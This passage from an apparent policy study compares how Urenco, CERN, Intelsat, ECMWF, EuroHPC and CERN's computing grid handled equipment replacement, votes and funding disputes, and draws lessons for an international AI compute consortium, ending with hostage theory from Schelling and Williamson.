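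France's agreement with Urenco is the closest of these cases to a refresh. Eurodif's diffusion plant was obsolete, and the only practical supplier of new machines belonged to Urenco, a rival. France also had little time. The preamble to the Treaty of Cardiff, published by the UK government, says Areva wanted to replace the plant "as soon as possible". France and the three Urenco governments signed the treaty on 12 July 2005, and it took effect on 1 July 2006.

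Urenco gave up half of its centrifuge maker, Enrichment Technology Company. Areva could buy and run the machines, but they came as "black boxes", with the design kept secret even from the companies operating them. France had to promise that plants using the technology on its territory would not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. It also joined a committee of the four governments that protects the secrets. France got its new plant only after other governments had set conditions on how it could use the equipment. An exporting state could impose similar conditions on an AI consortium.

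Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) say in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that Dutch ratification took two years of parliamentary debate. Less than a year passed between signature and entry into force, so the two-year figure can be right only if it includes debate before the signing. The theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, which helped Pakistan to build nuclear weapons, had made Dutch politicians especially cautious.

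Areva also wanted to use the shared centrifuges in its own plant in the United States. All five governments had to agree to another treaty to allow this. They signed it in Paris in January 2011 and it took effect a year later, but Areva never built the plant.

### The sale that failed

By 2013 all of Urenco's owners were ready to sell. The British government wanted to reduce its debt. The German utilities had been trying to leave for over a decade, and their government had decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power. The Dutch had opposed a sale as recently as 2012, but in May 2013 they agreed to sell too, partly because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company. The company was worth about $15 billion by some estimates, or $5 billion for each country's third.

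The owners agreed to sell but not on how much control to keep afterwards. The Dutch wanted the three governments to be able to approve new shareholders, take away their votes if necessary, dismiss directors who put security at risk and veto any later sale. The other owners and some potential buyers replied that nobody would want the shares on those terms. The Joint Committee had to be unanimous, so the Dutch could hold out. Hibbs and Rengifo thought an agreement might come in November 2013, but three years later the plan had stalled. In January 2018 Dutch members of parliament were still proposing that their government not sell its shares under any conditions (Ronnes, 2018, *Motie van het lid Ronnes c.s.*).

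The cause was mostly national politics and money, and the age of the centrifuges played no part. The plants kept running throughout. The failed negotiation left Urenco with the same owners, which was already the default under the treaty. In an AI consortium, three and a half years of deadlock over ownership would probably overlap with a round of chip replacement, and an owner hoping to sell would have little reason to pay for new chips first.

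### Growing without a public fight

Urenco's recent expansions have gone much more smoothly. The company announced a first new stage at Almelo in December 2023 and a second on 20 October 2025, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*. Each will add about 750,000 SWU a year, more than the total capacity the governments agreed for Almelo in 1979. The stages should open in 2027 and 2030 and raise the plant's capacity from about 5.1 million to 6.6 million SWU, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans*. Urenco is also adding 700,000 SWU at Eunice.

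No public dispute between the owners seems to have delayed either stage. There may have been a private dispute, since the Joint Committee's papers are secret, but nothing like the crisis of 1978 happened.

One reason is that Urenco's finances have improved. In the 1970s it was losing money, and the governments paid for most of its plants. The Netherlands alone put in 1.2 billion guilders between 1970 and 1983. Urenco has been profitable in almost every year since the mid-1980s, and it now builds when customers sign long contracts. World Nuclear News' *Urenco doubles expansion plans for uranium enrichment in the Netherlands* quotes the head of the Almelo plant saying that further expansion would depend on such contracts. The customers are also less controversial than Brazil's military government was, since many are Western power companies that want to stop buying from Russia.

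Urenco also already had a licence with enough capacity for the first new stage at Almelo, though not for both stages. The licence has allowed 6.2 million SWU a year since 2011. Urenco applied for it just before the Fukushima accident, when it expected to grow faster.

At Gronau, Urenco is fitting newer centrifuges into existing space, much as an AI consortium would do each time it replaced its chips. This has not needed a new treaty or caused an open quarrel among the three governments. An AI consortium might also avoid both if it earned enough from selling computing time to pay for its own chips. If it mainly did research or trained models for its members to use for free, it would have to ask their parliaments for money each time.

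### Britain's request for military enrichment

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which Britain has not produced since 1962. The United States has supplied it instead, but stopped making it in 1992 and has been using up old stocks. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) attributes the request to doubts about that supply. The treaty had been in force for 55 years by then, and no equipment at Urenco had worn out.

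The Treaty of Almelo bars Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine engines. The Panel thinks the partners would still be unlikely to approve military production at the shared Capenhurst plant, because the governments founded Urenco for commercial work. Britain could more easily build a separate plant with the same centrifuges. The treaty's ban on competing with Urenco applies only to commercial enrichment, and its limits on military use cover only Urenco itself and countries without nuclear weapons.

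The treaty would allow such a military plant, but Britain's partners could still block it, because Britain would need new machines from Enrichment Technology Company. The Dutch, German or French side could tell its representatives there to vote against the order. Members of an AI consortium would have a similar opportunity each time the consortium replaced its chips.

The Dutch do not intend to use theirs. On the day of the announcement, their foreign minister told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, and that Britain had reserved the right, when the company was founded, to use the technology for defence. The Panel could not tell whether anyone had put this reservation in writing. Germany had made no public statement by the time of the Panel's analysis. France is unlikely to object, since its own centrifuge plant supplies fuel for naval reactors. The request will therefore probably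 succeed, though it raises a question about military use that the founders left partly open in 1970.

### CERN's rules and the machine Britain refused

CERN has no customers to help pay for it, and its members decide how much to spend. Contributions follow national income, so Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the budget, but each member has one vote. Most Council decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds of the members voting, so under the formal rules no single country can veto a new collider. Admitting a new member requires unanimity. Members can decline to join a project outside CERN's basic programme, and those that do neither pay for it nor vote on it.

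The first big test was a proton accelerator that CERN's physicists wanted to build at a new laboratory. Its energy would be 300 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), more than ten times that of the Proton Synchrotron (PS). In June 1968 Britain refused to take part because of the cost. The other member states could have gone ahead, but each would have had to pay more, and several were competing to host the laboratory.

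In 1970, John Adams, the British engineer who had led the construction of the PS, broke the deadlock by proposing to build the machine beside the existing laboratory near Geneva and use the PS to feed it with protons. His plan cut the cost to 1.15 billion Swiss francs and ended the contest between sites. Britain joined that December, and the Council approved the project on 19 February 1971, two years and eight months after the British refusal. The machine opened in 1976 as the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS).

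The compromise depended on the PS, which was already 11 years old but could still serve as the injector, so the members did not have to buy a new one. CERN later saved money again by putting the LHC in LEP's tunnel. Old AI chips would not make a new cluster cheaper in this way.

### Approving the LHC, then cutting its budget

The next collider, LEP, caused less trouble. The Council approved it in 1981 after CERN's managers agreed to build it without raising the annual budget, which meant closing another collider early.

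The LHC was harder to approve. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members supported it, easily enough under the voting rules, but Germany and Britain held out. Together they paid more than a third of CERN's budget, so the Council left the vote open instead of going ahead without them. The two countries argued that France and Switzerland gained more than the other members from hosting CERN and should pay more.

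France and Switzerland agreed to make extra contributions, and the Council approved the LHC on 16 December, six months after the first vote. The other members accepted a budget that would not keep up with inflation. CERN also planned to build the machine in two stages, starting with about two-thirds of the main magnets, unless countries outside CERN contributed enough to install them all at once.

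The agreement lasted less than two years. In 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, asked to reduce its contribution, and other governments were happy to save money. That December the Council cut contributions by 7.5 per cent for 1997, rising to 9.3 per cent from 2001, and let CERN borrow to cover the gap. It also decided to build the LHC in a single stage, with money promised by countries outside CERN. The members had reopened the LHC's funding while CERN was building it, although CERN had not bought a new machine or lost an old one since they approved it.

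A consortium can therefore have trouble over money even when no purchase is due. The 1994 vote suggests that majority voting protects a consortium less when the dissenting members pay a large share of the costs, because the others may have enough votes to go ahead but not enough money.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now has to decide what will follow the LHC, which is due to stop in 2041. In 2020 its members made an electron–positron collider their highest priority after the LHC, according to CERN. A feasibility study followed in 2025. On 22 May 2026 the Council chose the Future Circular Collider, a 91-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland, as the preferred option. The 25 member states aim to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

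The collider would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, several billion more than CERN can find in its normal budget. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that many members may be unable to contribute more because they are spending heavily on defence. CERN hopes for help from the European Union, the United States, Japan and China. Private donors have pledged $1 billion, about 5 per cent of the cost. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted that the funding talks would be difficult.

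Germany's position again matters most. In 2024 its research ministry announced that it could not afford its expected contribution of €4–5 billion, and three other members said they were undecided, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. Germany has no formal veto, but the other members would struggle to replace its contribution, which would be between a quarter and a third of the total.

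CERN could build a smaller version with two collision points instead of four and a narrower research programme. That would save about 15 per cent, or roughly half of what Germany was expected to pay. Deeper cuts would be difficult because digging the tunnel accounts for more than a third of the cost. This time, CERN can reuse the old tunnel only if it falls back on a less capable machine.

The physicists also face competition from China, which has plans for a similar collider. The scientists behind those plans would rather join CERN's project, but if CERN has not approved it by 2029, they will ask their government to fund the Chinese one. Even on the current schedule, CERN's new collider would not start collecting data until about 2045, four years after the LHC closes. CERN's members can take eight years between making the new collider a priority and deciding whether to build it because the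 LHC will be useful for most of that time.

### What set off the disputes

| Episode | Trigger | Who could block it | Main concession | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Almelo, 1976–78 | New capacity for an export customer | Any Urenco government, and the Dutch parliament | The Dutch accepted the sale and a German plant | Two and a half years |
| Urenco's American plant, 1992 | New capacity abroad | Four governments | The United States accepted the Almelo conditions | Two and a half years from signature to entry into force |
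| French centrifuges, 2005 | Replacement of an obsolete French plant | Four governments | Urenco shared its centrifuge maker; France accepted limits on use | One year from signature to entry into force |
| Areva's American plant, 2011 | Use of the shared technology in another country | Five governments | The owners let the technology into a second American project | One year from signature to entry into force |
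| Sale of Urenco, 2013–16 | National budgets and Germany's nuclear phase-out | Any Urenco government | None | Three and a half years, without a sale |
| British military fuel, 2026 | Defence needs | The Dutch, German and French sides | Not yet settled | Under way |
| 300 GeV machine, 1968–71 | New machine | The largest contributors, in practice | A cheaper design on the existing site | Two years and eight months |
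| LHC approval, 1994 | New machine | The largest contributors, in practice | Extra payments by the hosts | Six months |
| CERN's budget cuts, 1996 | German finances | A third of the members voting | Lower contributions, with borrowing to fill the gap | Less than a year |
| Future Circular Collider, since 2020 | New machine | The largest contributors, in practice | Not yet settled | Eight years, if the Council decides in 2028 |

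Five of the ten episodes were about new capacity or a new machine, two were about sharing technology, and three were mainly about politics or national budgets. The categories overlap. The argument over Brazil, for example, was about both a bigger plant and a foreign dictatorship. Ten is a minimum, because the list leaves out smaller disputes and anything the Joint Committee kept private.

Urenco had six of these episodes in the 55 years since its treaty took effect, or about one every nine years. Two were about capacity, two about technology and two about politics. CERN had four, three of them about new machines. CERN approved a major machine or upgrade in 1971, 1981, 1994 and 2016, and if it decides on the next in 2028, the average gap will be about 14 years. Members of an AI consortium with five-year chips would face a comparable purchase nearly three times as often as CERN's members.

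At Urenco's rate, a consortium could expect political disputes to cause about three major renegotiations in 30 years, whatever equipment it owned. Replacing equipment five times in that period would bring the total to eight, or somewhat fewer if the members settled a political dispute and a purchase in the same talks. Shorter equipment life could therefore more than double the number of serious negotiations.

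Long-lived equipment also gave Urenco and CERN time. The PS went on producing results for the two years and eight months it took to settle the 300 GeV dispute. An AI cluster that started near the frontier would be far behind after a delay that long.

How much trouble each chip refresh caused an AI consortium would depend on what its members wanted to buy. Urenco's refit at Gronau suggests that owners can replace equipment with little dispute when the new machines do the same job and customers cover the cost. CERN's members argued most when they had to fund something much bigger than before. A consortium that only wanted to keep its cluster running could perhaps make replacement routine, as Urenco has, but one that wanted to stay at the frontier would be asking its members to fund the equivalent of a new collider every few years.

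## Shared satellites and supercomputers that are replaced every few years

Urenco and CERN seldom replace their main machines, so their history is a poor guide to how members behave when they have to buy new equipment every few years. Four other shared systems are more like an AI cluster in this respect. Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a supercomputer for its member states, EuroHPC buys supercomputers jointly for the EU and participating countries, and CERN processes its data on a worldwide grid of computers. All four have replaced their equipment repeatedly, and none broke up over it.

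### Intelsat's satellites

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own satellites that would relay telephone calls and television between continents. The first, Early Bird, had a design life of 18 months.

| Generation | First successful launch | Design life | Telephone circuits per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat I (Early Bird) | 1965 | 18 months | 240 |
| Intelsat II | 1967 | 3 years | 240 |
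| Intelsat III | 1968 | 5 years | 1,200 |
| Intelsat IV | 1971 | 7 years | 5,000 to 8,000 |

Nobody could repair or refuel these satellites in orbit. Some lasted longer than their makers promised. Early Bird worked for almost four years, but by then much larger satellites had surpassed it. The capacity of a new satellite grew at least twentyfold between 1965 and 1971, or about 1.7-fold a year, whereas centrifuges have improved by less than 5 per cent a year. By 1997 Intelsat had launched eight numbered generations of satellites, one every four to five years on average.

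### American votes and American contracts

The interim agreement of 1964 favoured the United States. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought's study of whether an AI project could copy the organisation, describes how votes followed each member's expected use of the satellites, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States a little over 60 per cent. New members could take no more than 17 per cent in total from the founders, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system.

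The allies got a limited veto. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so they had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share. The Europeans could therefore delay a new satellite for two months, but could not stop it if those three countries sided with the Americans. A veto that weakens with time would suit an AI consortium too, because at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, a cluster would lose about 14 per cent of its relative power in 60 days.

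Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought, but members quarrelled over who got the work. They could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched the best bids on price and quality, and American companies were well ahead. A paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives on the later agreement explains that the United States wanted a single worldwide system, while Europe and Japan also wanted regional ones, to give their own electronics companies work. It also notes that Intelsat could at first act only through one of its members, COMSAT. COMSAT, the largest owner, was therefore also the manager and the buyer.

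The Americans had promised to renegotiate in return for quick agreement in 1964. Talks opened in February 1969 and went through three full conferences. A joint proposal from Japan and Australia became the basis for a compromise, members agreed the text in May 1971, and the new treaty took effect in February 1973.

Intelsat kept replacing its satellites during those four years. COMSAT's history of its first decade lists further Intelsat III launches in 1969, the year the talks began, and four Intelsat IV launches in 1971 and 1972. The interim rules stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so members could argue about who should control Intelsat without delaying the next satellite. If an AI consortium's founding agreement expired after the first set of chips, its members would have to settle who controls the consortium and how to replace the chips at the same time.

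### Shares that followed use

The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), capped any one member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. Large decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. While COMSAT held more than a third of the votes, it could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block a decision under the second rule. COMSAT would also stop managing the system by early 1979, and Intelsat had to invite worldwide bids for most of its purchases.

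Each member's ownership share equalled its share of the members' total use of the satellites, with a small minimum for members that hardly used them. The ownership share also determined how much of the next satellites each member had to pay for. The operating agreement, in the text published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, based the shares on use over the previous six months. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records the delegates' earlier discussion of how often to adjust the shares.

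The rule removed one of the main disputes that members might have had at each purchase. In the five-member AI consortium that spends €10 billion on each set of chips, a member that doubled its use while the others kept theirs the same would see its share rise from 20 to 33 per cent. It would owe €3.3 billion for the next set and the others about €1.7 billion each, without any negotiation. But this assumes that the cluster has spare capacity, as a new satellite usually did. In a full cluster, a member could double its use only by taking time from the others, and it would gain votes as well. If the cluster's most valuable product was a trained model, a small amount of computing time at the right moment could also be worth more than months of routine work.

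Intelsat also had advance permission to spend. Its operating agreement capped members' capital at $500 million, and the board could raise that cap by a tenth. Anything beyond that needed a two-thirds vote of the signatories. The signatories were often national telephone companies or postal administrations, which earned money from the calls the satellites carried, so a new satellite did not need approval from every member's parliament.

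Members could leave easily, on three months' notice, although they normally still had to pay their share of contracts approved before then. A member that fell three months behind on its payments automatically lost its rights, and the others could expel it after another three months. When the United States registered the treaty in 1981, it recorded only one withdrawal, by the Republic of China (Taiwan) in December 1976. The People's Republic joined the following August, so the reason was almost certainly diplomatic.

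Intelsat, which was owned by states, had a near-monopoly for more than a decade, then lost business to domestic satellites, regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables. This competition eventually led its members to privatise it in 2001. They kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to protect the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the private company uses. These have outlasted every satellite that occupied them, and the remaining members now argue about them. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) says that members have lost several positions in recent years. The state responsible for one position asked to cancel it four days before a rule designed to protect it took effect. In an AI cluster, the site and its grid connection would be most like an orbital position, and the host state would control both.

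### The weather centre's supercomputers

ECMWF is the closest of the four to a shared AI cluster, because its members jointly pay for one supercomputer and replace it when it becomes too slow. Its founding convention took effect in November 1975, and it issued its first regular forecasts in 1979. It now has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Members contribute in proportion to national income. Their Council adopts the budget and decides on major equipment, under voting rules that consider both how many members are in favour and how much each member pays.

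The centre has changed supplier four times, from Cray to Fujitsu, then to IBM in 2002, back to Cray in 2014 and to Atos in 2022. Contracts now usually aim for four years of service (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*). Machines can stay longer, as the Cray installation did, with a $36 million upgrade during its service (R&D World). At each change, the centre runs the old and new machines side by side until it trusts the new one with the daily forecast.

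The Atos purchase shows how the members decide. The centre invited bids in November 2018 and closed the competition in March 2019. Committees of member states reviewed the result, and the Council authorised the contract that December, as ECMWF later described. The four-year contract was worth over €80 million and was to provide about five times the performance of the existing machine. The last stage of the previous purchase was even faster. The Council approved the Cray contract on 19 and 20 June 2013 and the centre signed it on 24 June, according to ECMWF's *Contract for new high-performance computing facility signed* (2013).

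By the time the Council votes, it knows the supplier, the price and the promised speed. Members can still refuse, but they have less to bargain over than if they had to choose the machine themselves. An AI consortium could buy clusters the same way, although a bidder can promise only that a new cluster will be several times faster than the old one, not that it will be close to the best in the world.

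Members also get much the same thing from the computer. They can use a quarter of its capacity for their own work. The rest mainly supports forecasts and research that serve all of them, and one member's use of a forecast takes nothing away from the others.

### From Reading to Bologna

The centre's first computers stood at its headquarters in Reading, England. When it needed a larger building with more power, member states offered sites, and in 2017 the Council chose Bologna, in Italy. The centre installed the Atos machine there and kept the Cray running in Reading until the new one could take over in 2022. The headquarters stayed in Britain. In 2025, 305 of the staff worked in Reading, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna.

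The short life of the equipment made this change of host much easier. By 2022 the Cray was near the end of its service and the members had little to lose by leaving it behind, whereas CERN could hardly leave a 27-kilometre tunnel. An AI consortium's members could also tell a difficult host that the next set of chips would go elsewhere, but they would need to start early. The forecasts moved to Bologna five years after the site was chosen, about as long as the cloud companies expect an AI chip to last.

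### The purchase due by 2027

The centre is now trying to buy its next machine. In mid-2025 its outgoing director-general, Florence Rabier, said her tasks for her last six months included securing the funding decision and starting the procurement (ECMWF, 2025). Bids were due on 18 February 2026. The current agreement runs until the end of October 2027, but ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* mentions an option to extend it by a month or a quarter at a time. If the members fail to agree, the centre would therefore, by default, keep producing the forecast on an older computer.

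They may need that option. The centre took about three years after bidding closed to put the Atos machine into full service. At the same pace, the next one would start in early 2029, more than a year after the current agreement ends. But the last purchase was unusually slow because it involved a new building in another country.

Funding is also less certain than usual. The Council discussed future computing needs and the risks of not meeting them on 16 June 2026, but ECMWF (2026) announced no purchase afterwards. The same month, at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, the centre publicly urged its 35 supporting states to pay for the next machine. Florian Pappenberger, the new director-general, said in ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* that "maintaining capability is far more effective than trying to rebuild it later."

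Two recent changes give members reasons to question the bill, though a public appeal does not prove that they are reluctant. In October 2025 the centre made all its real-time forecast data free to everyone, including countries that pay nothing. It also began running AI forecasts that use up to 1,000 times less energy than its conventional ones. The centre argues that it still needs the conventional forecasts for fine detail, and that training better AI models will take more computing power.

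### EuroHPC's changing partnerships

EuroHPC, founded in 2018, sets up a new partnership for each supercomputer. For its most powerful machines, the EU pays up to half the cost and the host country, or a group of countries, pays the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine, and each side gets computing time in proportion to what it paid. Under rules adopted in 2021, EuroHPC can transfer the machine to the host, sell it or scrap it, starting five years after it passes its acceptance tests.

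Ownership can therefore end on terms that everyone knew at the start. If the partners don't want to buy another machine together, the host can keep the old one and the others can put their money elsewhere. Ten countries backed LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, but only six of them are backing its successor, LUMI-AI. Sweden, one of the other four, is setting up its own AI supercomputer. Among the four systems, this is the clearest case of partners dropping out between machines, and it caused no crisis because LUMI's members had never promised to buy its replacement.

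EuroHPC as a whole continues to add machines. Its Jupiter supercomputer in Germany is among the ten most powerful in the world, and another machine of that class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Placing new machines with different hosts spreads the benefits, but it leaves the EU without a single site whose computing power grows with each purchase.

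Owners do not have complete control over who uses their machine. Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop (2026), in *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*, studied a small quantum computer in the Netherlands that Dutch, Belgian and French partners are acquiring with EuroHPC. Export controls on components, the vendor's terms, national research priorities and the hosting agreement all constrain its access rules. Lane and colleagues also note that hosting agreements often provide for upgrades in advance. Doing the same would reduce the number of decisions an AI consortium might have to reopen.

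### What the gigafactory rules add

In January 2026 EU governments extended EuroHPC's rules to AI gigafactories, which are meant to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's best existing AI sites. All the national delegations voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, participating states pay at least as much, and a consortium that can include private companies pays the rest and all the running costs. The EU and the states again receive computing time according to their contributions.

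EuroHPC owns the EU's part for at least five years from the start of operations. If ownership then passes to the consortium, the EU receives extra computing time equal to the remaining value of its part, instead of cash. The other partners don't have to pay the EU, but they still have to agree on the value. Suppose each of the seven planned sites cost €4.3 billion, all for computing equipment, and the EU paid 17 per cent of that, or about €730 million. With a six-year life, the EU's part at each site would be worth about €120 million after five years under straight-line depreciation. Under the sum-of-the-years'-digits method, it would be worth about €35 million, and the EU would get less than a third as much computing time.

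The regulation's only provision about new chips extends the EU's ownership if the gigafactory has a "substantial upgrade". The regulation does not oblige the EU or the states to pay for one, and it does not list a routine refresh among the decisions that need approval from the governments funding the site. Those decisions are mainly access deals with sensitive foreign users, changes of ownership or strategic purpose, and moving critical equipment outside the EU. So a consortium with enough money could probably replace the chips without a vote of the governments. That would remove several veto points, but the governments would also lose the chance to refuse new chips to a partner that had misused the old ones.

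A privately funded refresh could also dilute the public share, as it would for a member that skipped a payment. If the consortium spent another €4.3 billion, the EU's 17 per cent could fall to 8.5 per cent if past payments still counted, or eventually to nothing if they didn't. The partners will need to settle this in each site's hosting agreement, preferably before they know how much a second set will cost.

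The governments still vote on public oversight of each site. The EU has half the votes, and the states share the rest in proportion to the money each has committed to the site. Decisions need 75 per cent of all votes, including those of absent members, so the EU can block a decision alone, as can a state that provides more than half of the states' money.

Funding for even the first set of chips is still uncertain. When the EU invited bids in July 2026, it hoped for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed at that point and that the chips would still be American. EuroHPC can negotiate joint contracts for AI chips on behalf of all the sites,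 which might get them a better price, but the American government could still refuse an export licence.

### CERN's computing grid

CERN handles computers quite differently from colliders. The LHC produces far more data than CERN can process on site, so about 170 computing centres in some 40 countries share the work. Each centre belongs to a laboratory, university or national agency, which buys the machines, keeps them on its own premises and replaces them on its own schedule, typically every four or five years.

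The members coordinate through yearly pledges. The physicists running each experiment estimate how much processing power, disk and tape they will need. Independent experts check the estimates, and a board representing the funding agencies reviews them. Each agency then pledges what its centres will provide the following year. The underlying agreement is a memorandum of understanding, not a treaty, and an agency that provides less than it pledged faces no legal penalty.

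If pledges don't cover the request, physicists keep fewer copies of the data, run fewer simulations or wait longer for results. The funding agencies have mostly planned on flat budgets, so capacity grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Flat budgets avoid an annual argument about spending more, but they would not keep an AI consortium at the frontier.

The grid can spread its equipment so widely because physicists can split the work into millions of independent pieces, each covering a separate batch of collisions. If one centre stops contributing, the others can carry on. Training a leading AI model does not split up like this, so a member that removed its machines during a run could stop the other members' machines too. The pledge system would suit an AI consortium better for running finished models or testing them for safety, because separate sites can do that work independently.

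### The four compared

| System | Replacement interval | Who decides | How members share the cost | If they fail to agree | Departures at a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Four to five years between generations | Two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors | By use | Existing satellites run until they fail | None apparent |
| ECMWF | Four-year contracts, sometimes extended | Council vote that takes account of contributions | By national income | The old computer stays on short extensions | None apparent |
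| EuroHPC | At least five years of joint ownership | The EU and the participating states | The EU pays up to half, the host side the rest | The host can take over the old machine | Four of LUMI's ten original backers |
| CERN's grid | Four to five years at each centre | Each funding agency for itself | Yearly pledges | Experiments get less computing | Members can lower their pledges instead |

None of the four systems lets a single ordinary member stop the others from buying new equipment, although the EU can block a EuroHPC purchase. The old equipment in each system also keeps working while members argue. These two features probably explain much of the systems' durability, and an AI consortium could write both into its treaty.

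The weather centre's record gives a rough idea of how reliable members can be. It has had around 20 members for much of its history and has changed supplier four times, so members have had roughly 80 chances to leave instead of helping to pay for a different machine. None appears to have done so. If the risk of a member leaving was independent and the same each time, 80 chances without a departure suggest that it was no more than about 4 per cent. But in the five-member example, a 4 per cent risk would give a unanimous consortium a 36 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. Even 40 years without a departure therefore can't show that a consortium with unanimous voting would last. Some members may also have voted against a purchase, lost and paid anyway, which a count of departures would miss.

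### How far they carry over to AI

These shared projects involved much smaller sums than an AI cluster would. The Atos contract cost about €20 million a year, and renewing the chips and network in Juijn and colleagues' cluster every four years would cost some 225 times as much. Intelsat's initial ceiling of $500 million is roughly $4 billion in today's money, but it covered the members' entire capital, which they could earn back from telephone calls. A finance ministry might let a weather service renew its share of a supercomputer without much discussion, but it would examine a request for €2 billion much more closely.

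Members also had little reason to fear what a partner would do with the new equipment. A better weather computer improves everyone's forecasts, and more satellite circuits let everyone make more calls. Intelsat's treaty excluded military use of its specialised services and left members free to build separate systems for national security, which the United States did. None of the supercomputers gave its owners a decisive military or commercial advantage. If the next set of AI chips might give such an advantage, a member could oppose buying it, even at a fair price and with the old chips worn out, because it distrusted the host or feared that a partner would gain too much.

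Intelsat is the best counterexample, because its satellites did matter strategically and one member dominated the technology. Forethought argues that this makes it a useful model for AI, while accepting that AI has higher stakes and more important military uses. Forethought's related proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and would avoid making major decisions permanent where possible. It also depends on the project having a monopoly on the most advanced AI, in law or in practice. Intelsat had close to a monopoly while it was replacing its first few generations of satellites, whereas an AI consortium would face several larger competitors from the start.

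The United States also had an unusual reason to share. It could have built the satellites alone, but it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have helped less. It accepted a cut in its share of the votes to 40 per cent because it had promised to renegotiate and still wanted its allies to take part. A host country that led the world in AI might also promise to renegotiate before the first chips arrived, but no longer need its partners' money or approval by the time those chips were replaced.

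## Whether an asset that loses value can be a hostage

A member's share in an AI cluster is a hostage, in the sense that the member would lose it by breaking its promise. As the chips age, the share loses value, so ordinary members have less reason to stay, but the host state also has less to gain by seizing the cluster.

### What makes a good hostage

Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court to guarantee a peace. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling explains why anyone would want to give a hostage. A kidnapper might want to free a prisoner but fear that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain if the prisoner could make a binding promise of silence. The prisoner could make the promise binding by confessing to a crime, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the prisoner talked.

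No court can reliably force governments to keep paying for a shared cluster. *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman 1985) considers how people might make contracts without such a court.

A hostage worth less than the gain from cheating has no effect. In one of Schelling's games, a player's commitment works only if the player would lose more than 2 points by breaking it. The other side also has to believe that the giver cares about the hostage. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't secretly dislike her. Members of an AI consortium could similarly doubt that a new government cares about chips its predecessor paid for. No hostage will deter cheating that the partners cannot detect, such as a secret training run.

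Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to companies, and Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, reworked the argument. In the model, a supplier buys special equipment before it knows whether its customer will take delivery. Suppose the equipment costs €10 and has no other use, and making the product costs another €30. The product may turn out to be worth anything from nothing to €100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier breaks even at a price of

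30 + 10 / (chance that the customer buys)

Without a hostage, the price is €50 and the customer buys half the time. If the customer posts a hostage worth €10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the price falls to €40 and the customer buys 70 per cent of the time. So a hostage can benefit the party that gives it by securing better terms.

The result depends on how much the hostage is worth to the supplier. If the supplier had no use for the hostage, the price would fall only to about €45.50. Cancelling would still hurt the customer, but the supplier would get no compensation for its wasted equipment.

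A holder who can use a hostage may want to keep it. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the uglier one when the hostage only has to show in advance that the king is trustworthy. To protect against later cheating, Williamson prefers a hostage that the holder values fully, because it also compensates the holder. Money would be ideal, except that the holder might provoke a breach or find a technicality to keep it.

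If an AI consortium's treaty let members expel a cheat and divide up its share, they could profit from a false charge. With five equal members and €10 billion of new chips, the other four would each gain €0.5 billion by expelling the fifth. They would gain less as the chips aged, and almost nothing just before a refresh. A short equipment life therefore makes the share a weaker hostage, but also a safer one to give, because the other members have less reason to seize it unfairly.

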